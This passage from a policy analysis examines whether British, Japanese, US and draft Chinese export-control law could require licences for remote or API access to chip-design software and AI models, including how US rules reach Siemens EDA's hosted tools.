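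Britain kept the same phrase when it took over the EU's earlier regulation after Brexit, so its law has the same ambiguity. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act instead requires permission for transactions that provide controlled technology, including programs. The trade ministry's guidance treats providing something as making it available for another person to use. That wording gives Japan the strongest textual basis of the three for requiring a licence for remote access.

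This suggests that some allies could control remote use of design tools by reinterpreting present law, while the United States probably needs a new statute. Those allies would also need the tool on their own control lists, and the 3D992 entry for packaging tools is an American control. None of this shows that German, British or Japanese officials require licences for hosted design tools.

### China's draft

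China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and APIs. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The controls would thus apply if a Chinese company installed a restricted closed model on a server in Brazil, but not if someone in Brazil sent prompts to the same model on a server in Beijing.

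The Chinese ministry's draft draws a line close to the one BIS drew in January 2025 between model weights and API access. Under the draft, Chinese companies could serve customers that American companies would have to turn away under a broad US rule. Beijing might still restrict API access by other means, and the ministry may change the draft.

### Siemens and a US control acting alone

Siemens EDA's US-origin software remains subject to the EAR wherever the company hosts it, so the company's German ownership is of limited help to Chinese customers trying to avoid US controls. Under the House bill, BIS could require a licence for a Shenzhen company to log in to that software on a server in Munich.

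If Siemens developed more of its tools in Germany, more of them could fall outside US controls. According to the ESD Alliance slides, a foreign-made product going to China is generally subject to the EAR only if more than 25 percent of its content is controlled US content, though separate rules cover some products made with American technology. BIS could lower that threshold to zero, as it did for certain chipmaking equipment in 2023. Germany might then object that the United States was regulating a German company's service in Germany, and Siemens could face conflicting instructions from the two governments.

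The US can press reluctant governments to cooperate. In the November chip rule, Commerce said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Using such threats against Germany over a small number of design-tool accounts would not be worthwhile. An agreement among the few governments whose companies make these tools would cause less friction, and they could start from the text of the existing joint control on gate-all-around software.

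The United States could control remote use of chip-design software before other countries do and still cover most of the market for some years. It could not do the same for AI models, because the main alternatives to American models come from Chinese companies that will not take part in an American control.
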